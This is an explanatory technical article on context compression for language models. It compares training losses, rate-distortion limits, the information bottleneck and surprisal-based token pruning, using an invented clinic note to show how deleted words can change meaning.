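# Context compression for language models: what each method is trained to keep

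## What context compression is and what a compressor can be said to minimize

Context compression replaces a long input to a language model with something shorter that the model can use. The replacement may be the same text with words deleted, a newly written summary, or a set of numerical vectors that no person can read. The compressor is the model or rule that produces the replacement, and the reader is the language model that uses it. Papers also call the reader the decoder or the target model. The compression ratio is the original length divided by the compressed length, so a ratio of 16× means the replacement is one sixteenth as long as the original.

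The usual aim, as *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) puts it, is to process fewer tokens while generating output sufficiently similar to what the model would have produced from the full input. "Sufficiently similar" needs a measure, and researchers have built compressors on quite different ones. A compressor that does well on one measure can drop exactly the details that another would have protected. A short invented passage, the clinic note, makes this easier to see:

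> The clinic cut Mrs Okafor's dose from 40 mg to 15 mg on 3 May. The cut was not due to side effects. The 40 mg tablets had run out. Parking is free on Sundays.

The new dose appears only once. The text before it makes 15 little more likely than 10 or 20, and the text after it wouldn't let anyone work it out. Deleting the short word "not" turns a denial of side effects into a report of them. The cause is harder to protect than either the dose or the "not" because no single word states it. A person has to infer from the third sentence, with some help from the second, that the clinic lowered the dose because it lacked tablets. The parking line is irrelevant to anyone asking about the medicine, but it is the only useful line for someone planning a Sunday visit.

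### Tokens, probabilities and losses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *CompLLM* (Berton, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens for Google's open model Gemma 3 and about 151,000 for Alibaba's Qwen 3. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It generates text by picking one token, appending it and repeating the process.

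The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In base 2, a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1024 has 10 bits. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when tokens follow one distribution $P$ and the model's probabilities are $Q$:

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_t P(t)\log Q(t)$$

Part of the cross-entropy comes from the uncertainty in $P$ itself and remains even when the model is perfect. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts that part, $D(P\,\|\,Q) = H(P,Q) - H(P,P)$, and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose a reader with the whole clinic note, asked for the current dose, gives 15 a probability of 0.9 and 40 a probability of 0.1, and the same reader with a compressed note gives each 0.5. The cross-entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.47 comes from the full-context reader's own uncertainty and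 0.53 is the KL divergence.

Most of the measures used in context compression are versions of these quantities. Write $x$ for the original context, $z$ for its compressed version, $x'$ for the text that follows the context, $q$ for a question, $y$ for a correct answer and $p$ for the reader's probabilities. Then:

- reconstruction loss is $-\log p(x \mid z)$, the surprisal of the original text given the compressed version;
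- continuation loss is $-\log p(x' \mid z)$, the surprisal of what comes next;
- distillation loss is $D\big(p(\cdot \mid x,q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z,q)\big)$, the gap between the reader with the full context and the reader without it;
- answer loss is $-\log p(y \mid z,q)$.

A distortion is any number that measures how bad it is to have $z$ instead of $x$. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) uses the answer loss and a coarser distortion, the 0/1 loss, which is 1 if the reader's most probable answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. The two can differ. If the reader of a compressed note assigns probability 0.4 to the correct answer, 15, and 0.3 to 40, the 0/1 loss is 0 but the answer loss is 1.3 bits. The paper's framework comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies the smallest distortion possible at a given size.

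*On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives all compressors one objective, which is to minimize the expected divergence between the reader's outputs from $z$ and from $x$, plus a penalty on the size of $z$. This makes the full-context output the target, a choice that the paper's own results make debatable. On Python code completion, compressors that turned a code repository into vectors beat the full-context reader by up to 28.3% on BLEU, a score of word overlap with a reference answer. A compressor with zero divergence could only have matched that reader. Some of the gain may come from training on similar code tasks, which the vector compressors received and the plain full-context reader apparently did not. Still, imitating the full-context reader and getting the answer right are separate aims, and a method trained for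 one need not be good at the other.

### Embeddings, attention and the stored keys and values

Inside the model each token first becomes an embedding, a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then mixes information between positions by attention. At every position $i$ a layer computes three vectors: a query vector $u_i$ (no relation to the user's question), a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query vector with the keys of the same and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

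$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i}\exp(u_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Attention runs only backwards, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, and the model stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Once it exists, the model generates from the cache and has no further need of the words. That is why a compressor need not output words at all: it can supply a smaller set of vectors for the reader to attend to.

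### What a long context costs

The context window is all the text a model can refer to while it responds, including the response. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of a million tokens for its recent Claude models. Filling one takes a lot of computation. Berton and colleagues separate this computation into a first pass over the prompt, which grows with the square of the prompt's length, and generating each new token, which grows in proportion to that length. Compressing the prompt by a factor of $C$ therefore divides the computation for the first pass by up to $C^2$ and for each new token by up to $C$. At 2× compression, they measured up to a fourfold cut in the time to the first token.

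Memory is the other constraint. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 GB to answer one question over 128,000 tokens. On a single H100 chip, the 8-billion-parameter version's peak throughput, in tokens per second, falls by a factor of 77 when the context grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

Users pay for input by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of 8 dollars per million input tokens, so a prompt of 500,000 tokens costs 4 dollars each time it is sent, and an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) may resend its whole history at every step. Compression at 16× would reduce the cost of that prompt to 25 cents. But text already in the provider's cache costs only 20 cents per million tokens to read again, or 10 cents for this prompt, which is less than the compressed prompt at full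 price. Caching therefore removes much of the financial case for compression when every request begins with the same text, but it frees no room in the context window because cached text still counts toward it. Some providers also charge a higher rate for long prompts. In May 2026, Google charged twice as much per input token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens.

Long contexts also make models less accurate, an effect known as context rot after Chroma's *Context Rot*, a 2025 test of 18 models. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 26 models on lengths from 8,000 tokens upwards. When they raised the upper limit from 128,000 tokens to a million, the combined score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell least, by 8.5%, while the score of one configuration of GLM-4.7 fell by 60.5%. Part of the average drop occurred because the researchers cut out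 the middle of texts that were too long for a model's window.

Researchers disagree about whether length itself hurts performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put essay text between the evidence and the question. On a task of summing variables, Llama ended 59% below a short-context baseline of 96%, while its score for retrieving the evidence dropped only 8%. Performance still fell when the researchers hid the added tokens from attention, keeping only the distance they created. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated that masking in a retrieval task and reached a different conclusion. At 32,000 tokens, a small Qwen model lost 46 points of accuracy when the filler was hidden and none when it was visible. Liu attributes the loss to the masking, which creates gaps between positions that are absent from training. Accuracy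 did fall when the added text competed with the evidence. Statements in the same format as the evidence, many of them giving a rival value for the thing asked about, reduced accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21, compared with 0.97 or more with neutral filler.

Liu's retrieval models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the task is synthetic. Whitespace padding lowered one model's score on exam questions, so length may well matter for reasoning. Going by the retrieval result, though, deleting the parking line would improve retrieval accuracy only slightly. The danger in the clinic note is that it contains two doses. If a compressor keeps "40 mg" and "15 mg" but drops "from" and "to", the reader can't tell which dose to use.

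### Text or vectors, with or without the question

Hard compression outputs ordinary text, either by selecting tokens from the source or by generating a summary (*Data Distribution Matters*, 2026). Selection is called extractive because every word comes from the original, while a summary in new words is called abstractive. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference on a passage about planets. Deletion leaves "solar system, Earth third closest planet Sun", while a paraphrase gives a shorter but normal sentence. The same kind of deletion could reduce the clinic note's second sentence to "cut due side effects", which is false.

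Soft compression outputs soft tokens, which are learned vectors that stand in for text. Some methods feed these vectors to the reader in place of word embeddings, and others supply keys and values for each layer. Soft tokens generally allow higher compression ratios than deletion, but nobody can check them by eye. Using them also requires access to the reader's internals, which companies selling a model through a text interface do not usually give. Hard compression works with any model that accepts text.

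A separate choice is whether the compressor receives the question. A query-aware compressor receives $x$ and $q$, and a query-agnostic one receives only $x$. The reader receives the question in both cases. If the question is why the clinic cut the dose, a query-aware compressor can keep the sentence about the tablets and drop the text about parking. A query-agnostic compressor has to decide what to keep without knowing what the question will be, but its output can be reused for any number of questions, whereas a query-aware compressor has to run again for each one.

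The table lists the main families with one or two early examples of each. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the pruning methods back to Selective Context and LLMLingua. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) briefly summarizes what the soft methods are trained on.

| Family | Examples | Output | Loss or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token pruning | Selective Context, LLMLingua | The original text with words deleted | A rule: keep the tokens with high surprisal under a language model, often a small one |
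| Gist tokens | Gisting | Stored keys and values at a few added positions | Distillation loss, approximated by ordinary instruction tuning |
| Soft-prompt autoencoders | In-context Autoencoder (ICAE) | A few vectors in place of word embeddings | Reconstruction and continuation loss, then answer loss |
| Recurrent memory tokens | Recurrent Memory Transformer, AutoCompressor | Vectors passed on from one segment of text to the next | Mainly continuation loss |
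| Learned summarizers | Nano-Capsulator | A new, shorter text | A loss for preserved meaning, plus a reward for usefulness to the reader |

In later methods, the form of a compressor's output does not determine its training loss. LLMLingua-2 also deletes tokens, but a trained classifier chooses which ones. xRAG gives the reader model a single vector per document, which looks like an extreme autoencoder, but it is trained mainly by distillation.

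Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a small KV cache to replace one long document for a frozen model, and compared two ways of training it. When they trained the cache to predict the document's own tokens, it reproduced the text perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did badly on questions that required anything other than recitation. When they instead trained it by distillation, on conversations about the document that the model had generated, it matched the model with the full document in context while using 38.6 times less memory. The training text changed along with the loss, so we can't attribute the difference to the loss alone, although a separate comparison also favoured distillation over next-token prediction.

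### Three senses of "implicit objective"

People talk about a compressor's implicit objective, or what it is "really" optimizing. The term "implicit objective" has at least three meanings, and a claim that is sound under one can be empty under another.

What a compressor minimizes can mean the loss it was trained on. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a compressor, ICAE, to turn up to 512 tokens into 128 vectors from which the reader model can restore the text. The paper gives the loss as a formula but leaves its consequence for particular details implicit. The loss adds up surprisal over all tokens and has no term for the harm a wrong word does, so the "not" in a clinic note may weigh no more than "Sundays", even though nobody chose that weighting. Sometimes the training run also differs from the formula. *Learning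 to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) defines its objective as a KL divergence, then approximates it by fine-tuning on sampled outputs.

A hand-written rule has no training loss, so its "implicit objective" has to mean a quantity that the rule optimizes. For example, a rule that scores each token by its surprisal and keeps the $k$ highest minimizes the total surprisal of the deleted tokens, among all ways of keeping $k$ tokens. If a deleted token scored higher than a kept one, swapping them would lower the total. This argument assumes that the scores are fixed, but they change as tokens are deleted. Deleting the first "40 mg" from the clinic note makes the second harder to predict. The rule also optimizes more than one quantity. Squaring every score preserves the ranking, so the same rule also minimizes the sum of squared surprisals of the deleted tokens. An implicit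 objective is therefore an interpretation of the rule that is useful for predicting what it will drop, and other interpretations may fit equally well.

Sometimes the compressor is a general-purpose model prompted to write a summary. This often happens in compaction, where a summary replaces an agent's accumulated history. If the model hasn't been trained specifically to compress, its objective can only be the preferences about what matters that it picked up from general training. This objective is the hardest of the three to state because there is no formula or rule to derive it from, and it has to be inferred from the summaries.

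*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tried to infer those preferences from behaviour. The study had 13 models, the newest from 2024, summarize clinical-trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. It then checked which questions each summary could still answer, since a model under a tight limit should drop what it ranks lowest. The rankings were very stable, with an average correlation of 0.98 between repeated runs. When the same models were asked to rate the importance of each question, their ratings correlated at only 0.33 with what their summaries had kept. The correlation with human experts' ratings was lower, at 0.24. In one example, physicians rated the statistical results of a trial 5.0 on a five-point scale. The models rated those results 4.0 when asked, but their summaries implied a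 rating of about 2.5.

Experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers, so in some fields experts hardly agree on a ranking to compare a model's with. The method also could not test for kinds of detail that every summary left out, because its questions came from the models' own summaries.

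## How the choice of loss decides what a small memory keeps

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, takes two things as given: a source, which is a probability distribution over what might need compressing, and a distortion. From these it gives the least average distortion possible at each size. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, work this out for a long string of independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability $p$. If the distortion $D$ is the fraction of bits that come back wrong, the smallest possible size, in stored bits per original bit, is

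$$R(D) = H(p) - H(D)$$

as long as $D$ is no larger than $p$ or $1-p$. Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, the average surprisal of one bit. A perfect record of fair coin flips takes 1 bit per flip. Someone who can put up with 11% errors needs only half a bit per flip, and no compressor can do better than that.

Whoever applies the theory must choose the distortion measure, and a bad choice gives an optimal solution to the wrong problem. Cover and Thomas mention speech coding, where a recording shifted slightly in time has a large squared error even though a listener would hear almost no difference. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method* that the distortion measure determines which features of a signal count as relevant, so choosing it arbitrarily also selects those features arbitrarily.

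When the source is a set of independent, normally distributed quantities and the distortion is total squared error, an optimal compressor allocates no bits to any quantity whose variance falls below a threshold. It therefore discards all changes in a quantity that hardly varies, even if those rare changes are the ones that matter.

### Three facts and room for one

Suppose a memory can hold only one of three independent yes-or-no facts, and its designer has to choose which one in advance. Fact A is a fair coin flip. Fact B takes its usual value 80% of the time, and fact C 90% of the time. Of the questions users ask, 90% are about B, 5% about A and 5% about C. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer about A or B and 100 for a wrong answer about C. The reader guesses the usual value of any fact that the memory leaves out.

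Suppose a memory has room for only one of three facts, A, B or C. To minimize reconstruction loss, it should store A, which removes 1 bit of surprisal, against 0.722 for B and 0.469 for C. Answer loss weights those bits by how often each fact is asked about. B accounts for 90% of questions and A and C for 5% each, so the memory should store B, which saves 0.9 × 0.722 = 0.650 bits per question, against 0.05 for A and 0.023 for C. To minimize expected penalty, the designer multiplies each fact's share of questions by the chance of guessing wrong without it and by the penalty for that error. The penalty is 100 for C and 1 for A or B, so the memory should store C, which saves 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 per question, against 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18 for B and 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025 for A.

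| Fact | Odds | Share of questions | Cost of an error | Reconstruction loss saved (bits) | Answer loss saved (bits) | Expected cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| B | 80/20 | 90% | 1 | 0.722 | 0.650 | 0.18 |
| C | 90/10 | 5% | 100 | 0.469 | 0.023 | 0.5 |

Each loss selects a different fact from the same source under the same budget. The best memory for reconstruction holds A and leaves an expected cost of 0.68 per question, more than three times the 0.205 left by the best memory for cost, which holds C. Counting wrong answers without weighting them by their cost would favour B again, because omitting C so rarely leads to a wrong answer.

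The case for storing C depends on numbers that a designer may know only roughly. If the loss from an error about C were below 36, or if fewer than 1.8% of questions were about C, B would be the better fact to store. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, a 2026 proposal for agent memory, builds on this kind of distortion measure, using the loss in decision quality.

The "not" in the clinic note could easily be a fact like C. If most dose cuts follow side effects, a reader without the word will usually guess the cause correctly. In Mrs Okafor's case it will guess wrong, and a doctor might then avoid a medicine she tolerates well.

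### The best possible prompt compressor

Nagle and colleagues turned this theory into a calculation for hard compression. They describe a compressor as a conditional distribution $P(z \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each shorter text $z$ when the prompt is $x$. If a compressor always produces the same output for a prompt, one $z$ has probability 1. The rate is the expected value of the compressed length divided by the original length, so a rate of 0.25 is about 4× compression. The distortion is either the answer loss (log loss) or the 0/1 loss, averaged over prompts, questions and correct answers. The distortion-rate function $D^*(R)$ is the lowest distortion any compressor can reach with a rate of at most $R$.

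Rate and distortion are both weighted sums of the probabilities $P(z \mid x)$, and so are the constraints on them. That makes the search for the best compressor a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem. The difficulty is its size, since it has one unknown for every pairing of a prompt with a possible shorter text. Nagle and colleagues therefore solve the dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value, which here has a single unknown:

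$$D^*(R) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda R + \sum_x \min_z \big[D_{x,z} + \lambda R_{x,z}\big]\Big\}$$

$D_{x,z}$ is the expected distortion from replacing $x$ with $z$, and $R_{x,z}$ is the length ratio, both multiplied by the probability of $x$. The unknown $\lambda$ sets how much weight length gets relative to distortion, so a high $\lambda$ favours short outputs. For a given $\lambda$, we can treat each prompt $x$ separately and choose the $z$ that minimizes $D_{x,z} + \lambda R_{x,z}$. Maximizing over $\lambda$ finds the value at which the average length fits the target.

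The dual makes the optimization easy, but measuring distortion still requires running the reader on every candidate $z$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion candidates of length two. So the researchers did the exact calculation on binary strings of four to ten bits, in which each bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. They asked seven questions about the strings, such as how many 1s a string has or whether it is a palindrome. The reader was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they fine-tuned for the task and then froze.

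Most existing pruners fell far short of the limit. Scores based on surprisal did well on a question that depends on where the string switches between 0 and 1, because in this source the switches are also the surprising tokens. They didn't generally do as well on the other questions.

Nagle and colleagues then built QuerySelect, a version of LLMLingua-2 (the pruner with a trained classifier) whose classifier reads the question along with the prompt. Adaptive QuerySelect also drops the fixed compression rate and keeps every token whose predicted probability of being needed exceeds a threshold, so it keeps more tokens for hard questions and fewer for easy ones. Only Adaptive QuerySelect beat the best possible query-agnostic compressor, and on one of the questions it matched the query-aware limit.

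For the palindrome question, a query-aware compressor may need to keep very little of the source. To train QuerySelect, the researchers labelled the tokens to keep, and when the answer was yes, they chose the shortest palindrome they could get by deleting tokens. A compressor that learns this has in effect answered the question itself and passed on a string that leads the reader to the same answer. This keeps the answer loss low but discards almost everything else about the original string.

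### From bit strings to sentences

For ordinary language, the researchers considered only deletions, which reduces the candidates for a prompt of $n$ tokens to $2^n$. This restriction had barely changed the limit for bit strings, but that is weak evidence about English. With only two symbols, deletions can produce many of the possible shorter strings, while an English paraphrase can use a short word that the source doesn't contain.

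The researchers tested ten prompts of at most 15 tokens, with four questions each. QuerySelect and Adaptive QuerySelect had the lowest distortion of the practical methods at low rates, but still fell well short of the best possible query-agnostic compressor. They suggest that this was partly due to the training labels, since GPT-4 had chosen which words to keep and its choices were not necessarily optimal. The best possible compressors had lower distortion than the full prompt, with about 70% fewer tokens when they saw the question and about 40% fewer when they didn't.

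Those savings probably overstate what a real compressor could reach. The optimal compressor chooses its deletions after scoring every candidate against the correct answer, on the same 40 questions used to report the result. For example, one prompt reads "The dog barked loudly at the passing mailman on a quiet street", and the reference answer to where the barking occurred is "On a quiet street." Cutting the prompt to its last four words may improve the score simply by making the model repeat the reference wording.

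This experiment used RougeL and BertScore to measure how similar an answer is to a reference. RougeL measures shared words in the same order, and BertScore compares embeddings. A score based on shared wording can stay high when an answer omits a small word that changes the meaning. If the reference is "The cut was not due to side effects" and the reader answers "The cut was due to side effects", the answer omits only one of the eight words, and its RougeL score is 0.93 out of 1. Nagle and colleagues call choosing a distortion measure that tracks meaning a crucial open problem.

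A larger test used story summaries from the NarrativeQA dataset, which run to hundreds of tokens. That is too long to try every deletion, so the test used a search limited to about 4,000 reader calls per summary. Without the question, pruners of the LLMLingua-2 family beat the search at most compression rates, so the search had missed better deletions. With the question, the search stayed far ahead of every practical method, including those that were also given the question. This search too used the reference answers, so part of its lead comes from information that no deployed compressor has.

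### What a limit in tokens leaves out

Classical rate-distortion theory lets the designer choose both the compressor and the decompressor. Nagle and colleagues fix the decompressor, which is the language model that reads the compressed text. This suits a model that can only be reached through a text interface, but a different model would give a different rate-distortion curve, and some of what the optimal compressor keeps will reflect quirks of Mistral 7B, the model they used.

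The limit also doesn't cover soft tokens. A method that trains the reader along with the compressor changes something that the calculation holds constant, and length in tokens is a poor measure of size when one vector can stand in for many words. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, count the budget in bits instead, so that the same bound applies to pruned prompts, vectors, KV caches and agent memories. If a memory carries $B$ bits and the correct answer $Y$ is one of $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers, the probability of error $P_e$ satisfies

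$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y\mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where $H(Y\mid Q)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question. Take an answer that is equally likely to be any of about a million numbers, or 20 bits. With a memory of 10 bits the bound puts the error rate at 45% or more.

The bound is valid but loose. Ten missing bits leave about a thousand equally likely numbers, so the true error rate in that example is 99.9%. For yes-or-no questions the right-hand side is at most zero, and the bound doesn't help with a choice like the one between A, B and C.

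### When nobody knows the questions

Even Nagle and colleagues' query-agnostic limit depends on knowing how often each question occurs. People who compress a document for later use rarely know these frequencies.

Reconstruction is not a neutral choice in that position, because minimizing reconstruction loss in the example amounts to assuming that every fact is equally likely to come up and that every bit is worth the same. If users asked about A, B and C equally often, storing each one would save 0.333, 0.241 and 0.156 bits of answer loss respectively, one third of the reconstruction figures.

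A compressor that can't see the question generally needs far more extra bits than $H(Q)$, the entropy of the question, which is the figure Colaco and Lahjouji give. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes a standard problem, INDEX, that shows why. Alice holds $n$ bits, Bob holds a number $i$, and Alice has to send one message from which Bob can work out her $i$th bit. Alice corresponds to a query-agnostic compressor, and Bob to a reader with a question. If Bob could speak first, he would send $i$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, and Alice would reply with a single bit. Since he can't, her message has to grow in proportion to $n$.

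*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof that when Alice's bits are random, her message must have at least $n(1 - H(1/3))$ bits, or about $0.08n$, for Bob to answer with an error rate of at most one third. This is Shannon's formula for coin flips again, with $p = 1/2$ and $D = 1/3$. If Alice has 1,024 bits and the question is equally likely to concern any of them, she needs at least 84 bits to get the error rate down to one third, and about 940 to get it down to 1%. On Colaco and Lahjouji's account, 11 bits should be enough, because the entropy of the question, $H(Q)$, is 10 bits. But $H(Q)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to tell the compressor the question, and a compressor that isn't told the question may have to keep nearly the whole context.

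Real documents are easier than INDEX because much of the text is predictable and users' questions cluster on a few topics. But doses, names, dates and account numbers are close to Alice's random bits, because a reader can't work them out from the rest of the text. If users might ask about any of hundreds of such details, no choice of loss will make a small memory reliable.

A system can avoid guessing what a later question will need by storing the original text outside the context window and searching it once the question arrives. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that being able to retrieve discarded material usually matters more than having a better score for deciding what to discard. This approach frees room in the context window but saves no storage.

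### Relevance to a chosen variable

Tishby and colleagues proposed a way to specify what matters without writing down a distortion. The designer names a second variable $Y$ that the compressed version should help to predict. The method, called the information bottleneck, rests on mutual information: $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the average uncertainty about $Y$. The best compressor is the one that minimizes

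$$I(Z;X) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The first term penalizes all the information that $Z$ retains about the context $X$, the second rewards information that helps to predict $Y$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At $\beta = 0$, every context gets the same compressed version. As $\beta$ grows, the compressor keeps finer distinctions.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the optimal compressor satisfies

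$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\,\exp\big[-\beta\, D\big(p(Y\mid x)\,\|\,p(Y\mid z)\big)\big]$$

so a KL divergence turns up as the effective distortion although nobody put it in. It compares the predictions about $Y$ from the full context with those from the compressed one, and its average is exactly the information about $Y$ that compression loses. Contexts that lead to the same predictions can share one compressed version at no loss. If $Y$ is Mrs Okafor's current dose, every note that ends with her on 15 mg can become the same $z$, whatever it reports about tablets or side effects. If $Y$ is the reason for the cut, the compressor can drop both doses.

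Most losses in context compression correspond to some choice of $Y$. The loss is reconstruction if $Y$ is the context itself, continuation if it is the text that follows, answer loss if it is the correct answer, and distillation if it is the output of a reader that saw the full context. With the bottleneck, the designer must therefore choose $Y$ instead of the distortion. The bottleneck also requires the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, which Tishby and colleagues assume is available.

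The information bottleneck gives no extra weight to errors with larger penalties. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the original case for mutual information was intuitive, and that the link to compression under log loss came later. Log loss counts every bit equally. If $Y$ is the answers and the reader knows the question, the bottleneck would store B in the three-fact example, because the penalty of 100 for an error about C is not in the formula.

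Nobody can compute these quantities for long texts, so methods approximate them. *QUITO-X* (2024) applies the bottleneck to query-aware pruning and approximates the mutual information with attention weights between the question and the context. Colaco and Lahjouji likewise interpret attention scores, surprisal and a model's own importance ratings as low-compute estimates of how much a deletion would worsen an answer that isn't available during compression.

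A rule that keeps whichever of the three facts has the highest surprisal, given their actual values, will store A whenever B and C both have their usual values, which happens 72% of the time. When C takes its rare value, with a surprisal of 3.3 bits, the rule stores C. A reader without C would make the error with a loss of 100 only in those cases.

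## Deleting tokens that a language model can predict

Selective Context and LLMLingua, both from 2023, prune ordinary text by keeping the words with the highest surprisal, which are the ones a language model gives the lowest probability. The idea is that a model can do without words it would have predicted anyway. *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage about scaling up language models on the assumption that more parameters improve performance. After the assumption was deleted, a model could still state it correctly when asked, because it had learned that in training. An unusual assumption would have had a high surprisal, so the pruner would have kept it.

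Selective Context first uses a language model, usually smaller than the one that will read the compressed text, to compute the surprisal of every token. It then merges tokens into phrases, adds up the surprisals within each phrase, and deletes the phrases whose totals fall below a chosen percentile. A small model is good enough for the scoring because much the same words have high surprisal under models of different sizes. *DAC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.835 between surprisals from the smallest Qwen2 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and those from the 72-billion version.

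Here is a simplified example of pruning the clinic note word by word. The surprisals are invented, and the pruner keeps every word with a surprisal of 4 bits or more.

| Surprisal of each word given all the words before it | Kept |
|---|---|
| The (2) clinic (9) cut (8) Mrs (7) Okafor's (12) dose (3) from (2) 40 (5) mg (0.2) to (0.3) 15 (4) mg (0.1) on (3) 3 (5) May (4) | clinic cut Mrs Okafor's 40 15 3 May |
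| The (2) cut (6) was (1) not (3) due (3) to (0.1) side (5) effects (0.1) | cut side |
| The (2) 40 (5) mg (0.3) tablets (4) had (2) run (5) out (0.5) | 40 tablets run |
| Parking (11) is (2) free (4) on (3) Sundays (5) | Parking free Sundays |

The pruner deletes 19 of the 35 words, or 54%, but the deleted words account for only 23% of the total surprisal. Most readers could restore "mg", "effects" and "out", but they would probably restore "cut side" as "the cut was due to side effects", which is the opposite of what the note says. The deleted "not" scores only 3 bits because the model gave it a probability of 1 in 8, while "Parking" scores 11.

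Selective Context makes "not" even more likely to be deleted because it merges words only into noun phrases. "The 40 mg tablets" gets the sum of its four words' scores, 11.3 bits, while "not" is scored alone at 3 bits.

In Li and colleagues' tests, pruning predictable tokens changed models' answers less than random deletion did, but the advantage shrank as more text was removed. With half the content gone, single-word overlap with the full-context answers (ROUGE-1) was 0.64, against 0.58 for random deletion. With 80% gone, it was 0.46 against 0.45, and GPT-3.5 declined to answer 27 of 200 questions, compared with none when it had the full text. Models may not be able to recover the deleted text by guessing. In one example, taken from a paper on self-driving cars, the source says that accurate mapping "becomes a difficult problem", but the pruned version stops at "becomes".

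### Budgets and repeated scoring

*LLMLingua* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a pruner designed for prompts that contain an instruction, worked examples and a question. By default, it keeps 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, and the examples share the rest of the token budget. If a prompt has 100 tokens of instruction, 1,850 of examples and 50 of question, and the target is 400 tokens, the instruction gets 85 and the question 45. That leaves 270 for the examples, about 15% of their length.

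LLMLingua first drops whole examples, keeping those with the highest average surprisal until they fill twice their budget, here 540 tokens. Then it prunes individual tokens in segments of 100. The small model scores each segment given the compressed version of the earlier segments, so the scores reflect most of what the pruner has already deleted, but within a segment the model still uses the original words.

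On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 78.9% with the full prompt, 79.1% when LLMLingua compressed it 5×, and 77.3% at 20×. With Selective Context, it scored 54.0% at 5× and 44.2% at 15×, the latter below the 48.8% it scored with no examples. Evaluating all tokens in a single pass lowered LLMLingua's 5× result from 79.1% to 72.9%, and removing the separate budgets for different parts of the prompt lowered it to 73.6%.

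Those results provide little evidence about whether facts survive pruning. LLMLingua cuts heavily from the examples, which are solutions to other problems, and keeps nearly all of the problem that GPT-3.5 has to solve.

### What surprisal pruning minimizes

Jiang and colleagues state their goal as a distillation loss, but their pruning algorithm never computes it. Instead, the algorithm relies on an assumption that Kummer (2026) identifies in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*: low-entropy tokens can be removed without losing any essential information.

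The quantity that the rule does approximately minimize is reconstruction loss. Call the kept tokens $x_K$ and the deleted ones $x_D$, and let $S$ be the surprisal of a whole sequence, $S(x) = -\log p(x)$. For a predictor that knows where the gaps are, the definition of conditional probability gives

$$-\log p(x_D \mid x_K) = S(x) - S(x_K)$$

The pruner can't change $S(x)$. To make the text as easy as possible to restore, it should therefore keep the tokens that are jointly most surprising. Their joint surprisal is a sum in which each kept token depends only on the kept tokens before it, and a single-pass pruner replaces this with the scores it has:

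$$S(x_K) = \sum_{i \in K} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{kept tokens before } i) \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in K} -\log p(x_i \mid \text{all tokens before } i)$$

Keeping the highest-scoring tokens maximizes the sum on the right. The two sums are equal if the deleted tokens give no information about the kept ones, which is rarely true of real sentences.

The surprisals of the deleted tokens add up to 29.6 bits. This is the information needed to correct a predictor that restores the clinic note from left to right, ignoring the words further on, if each mistake is corrected before it continues. The real reader gets no corrections, so if it guesses wrongly that side effects caused the cut, it interprets the rest of the note in that light.

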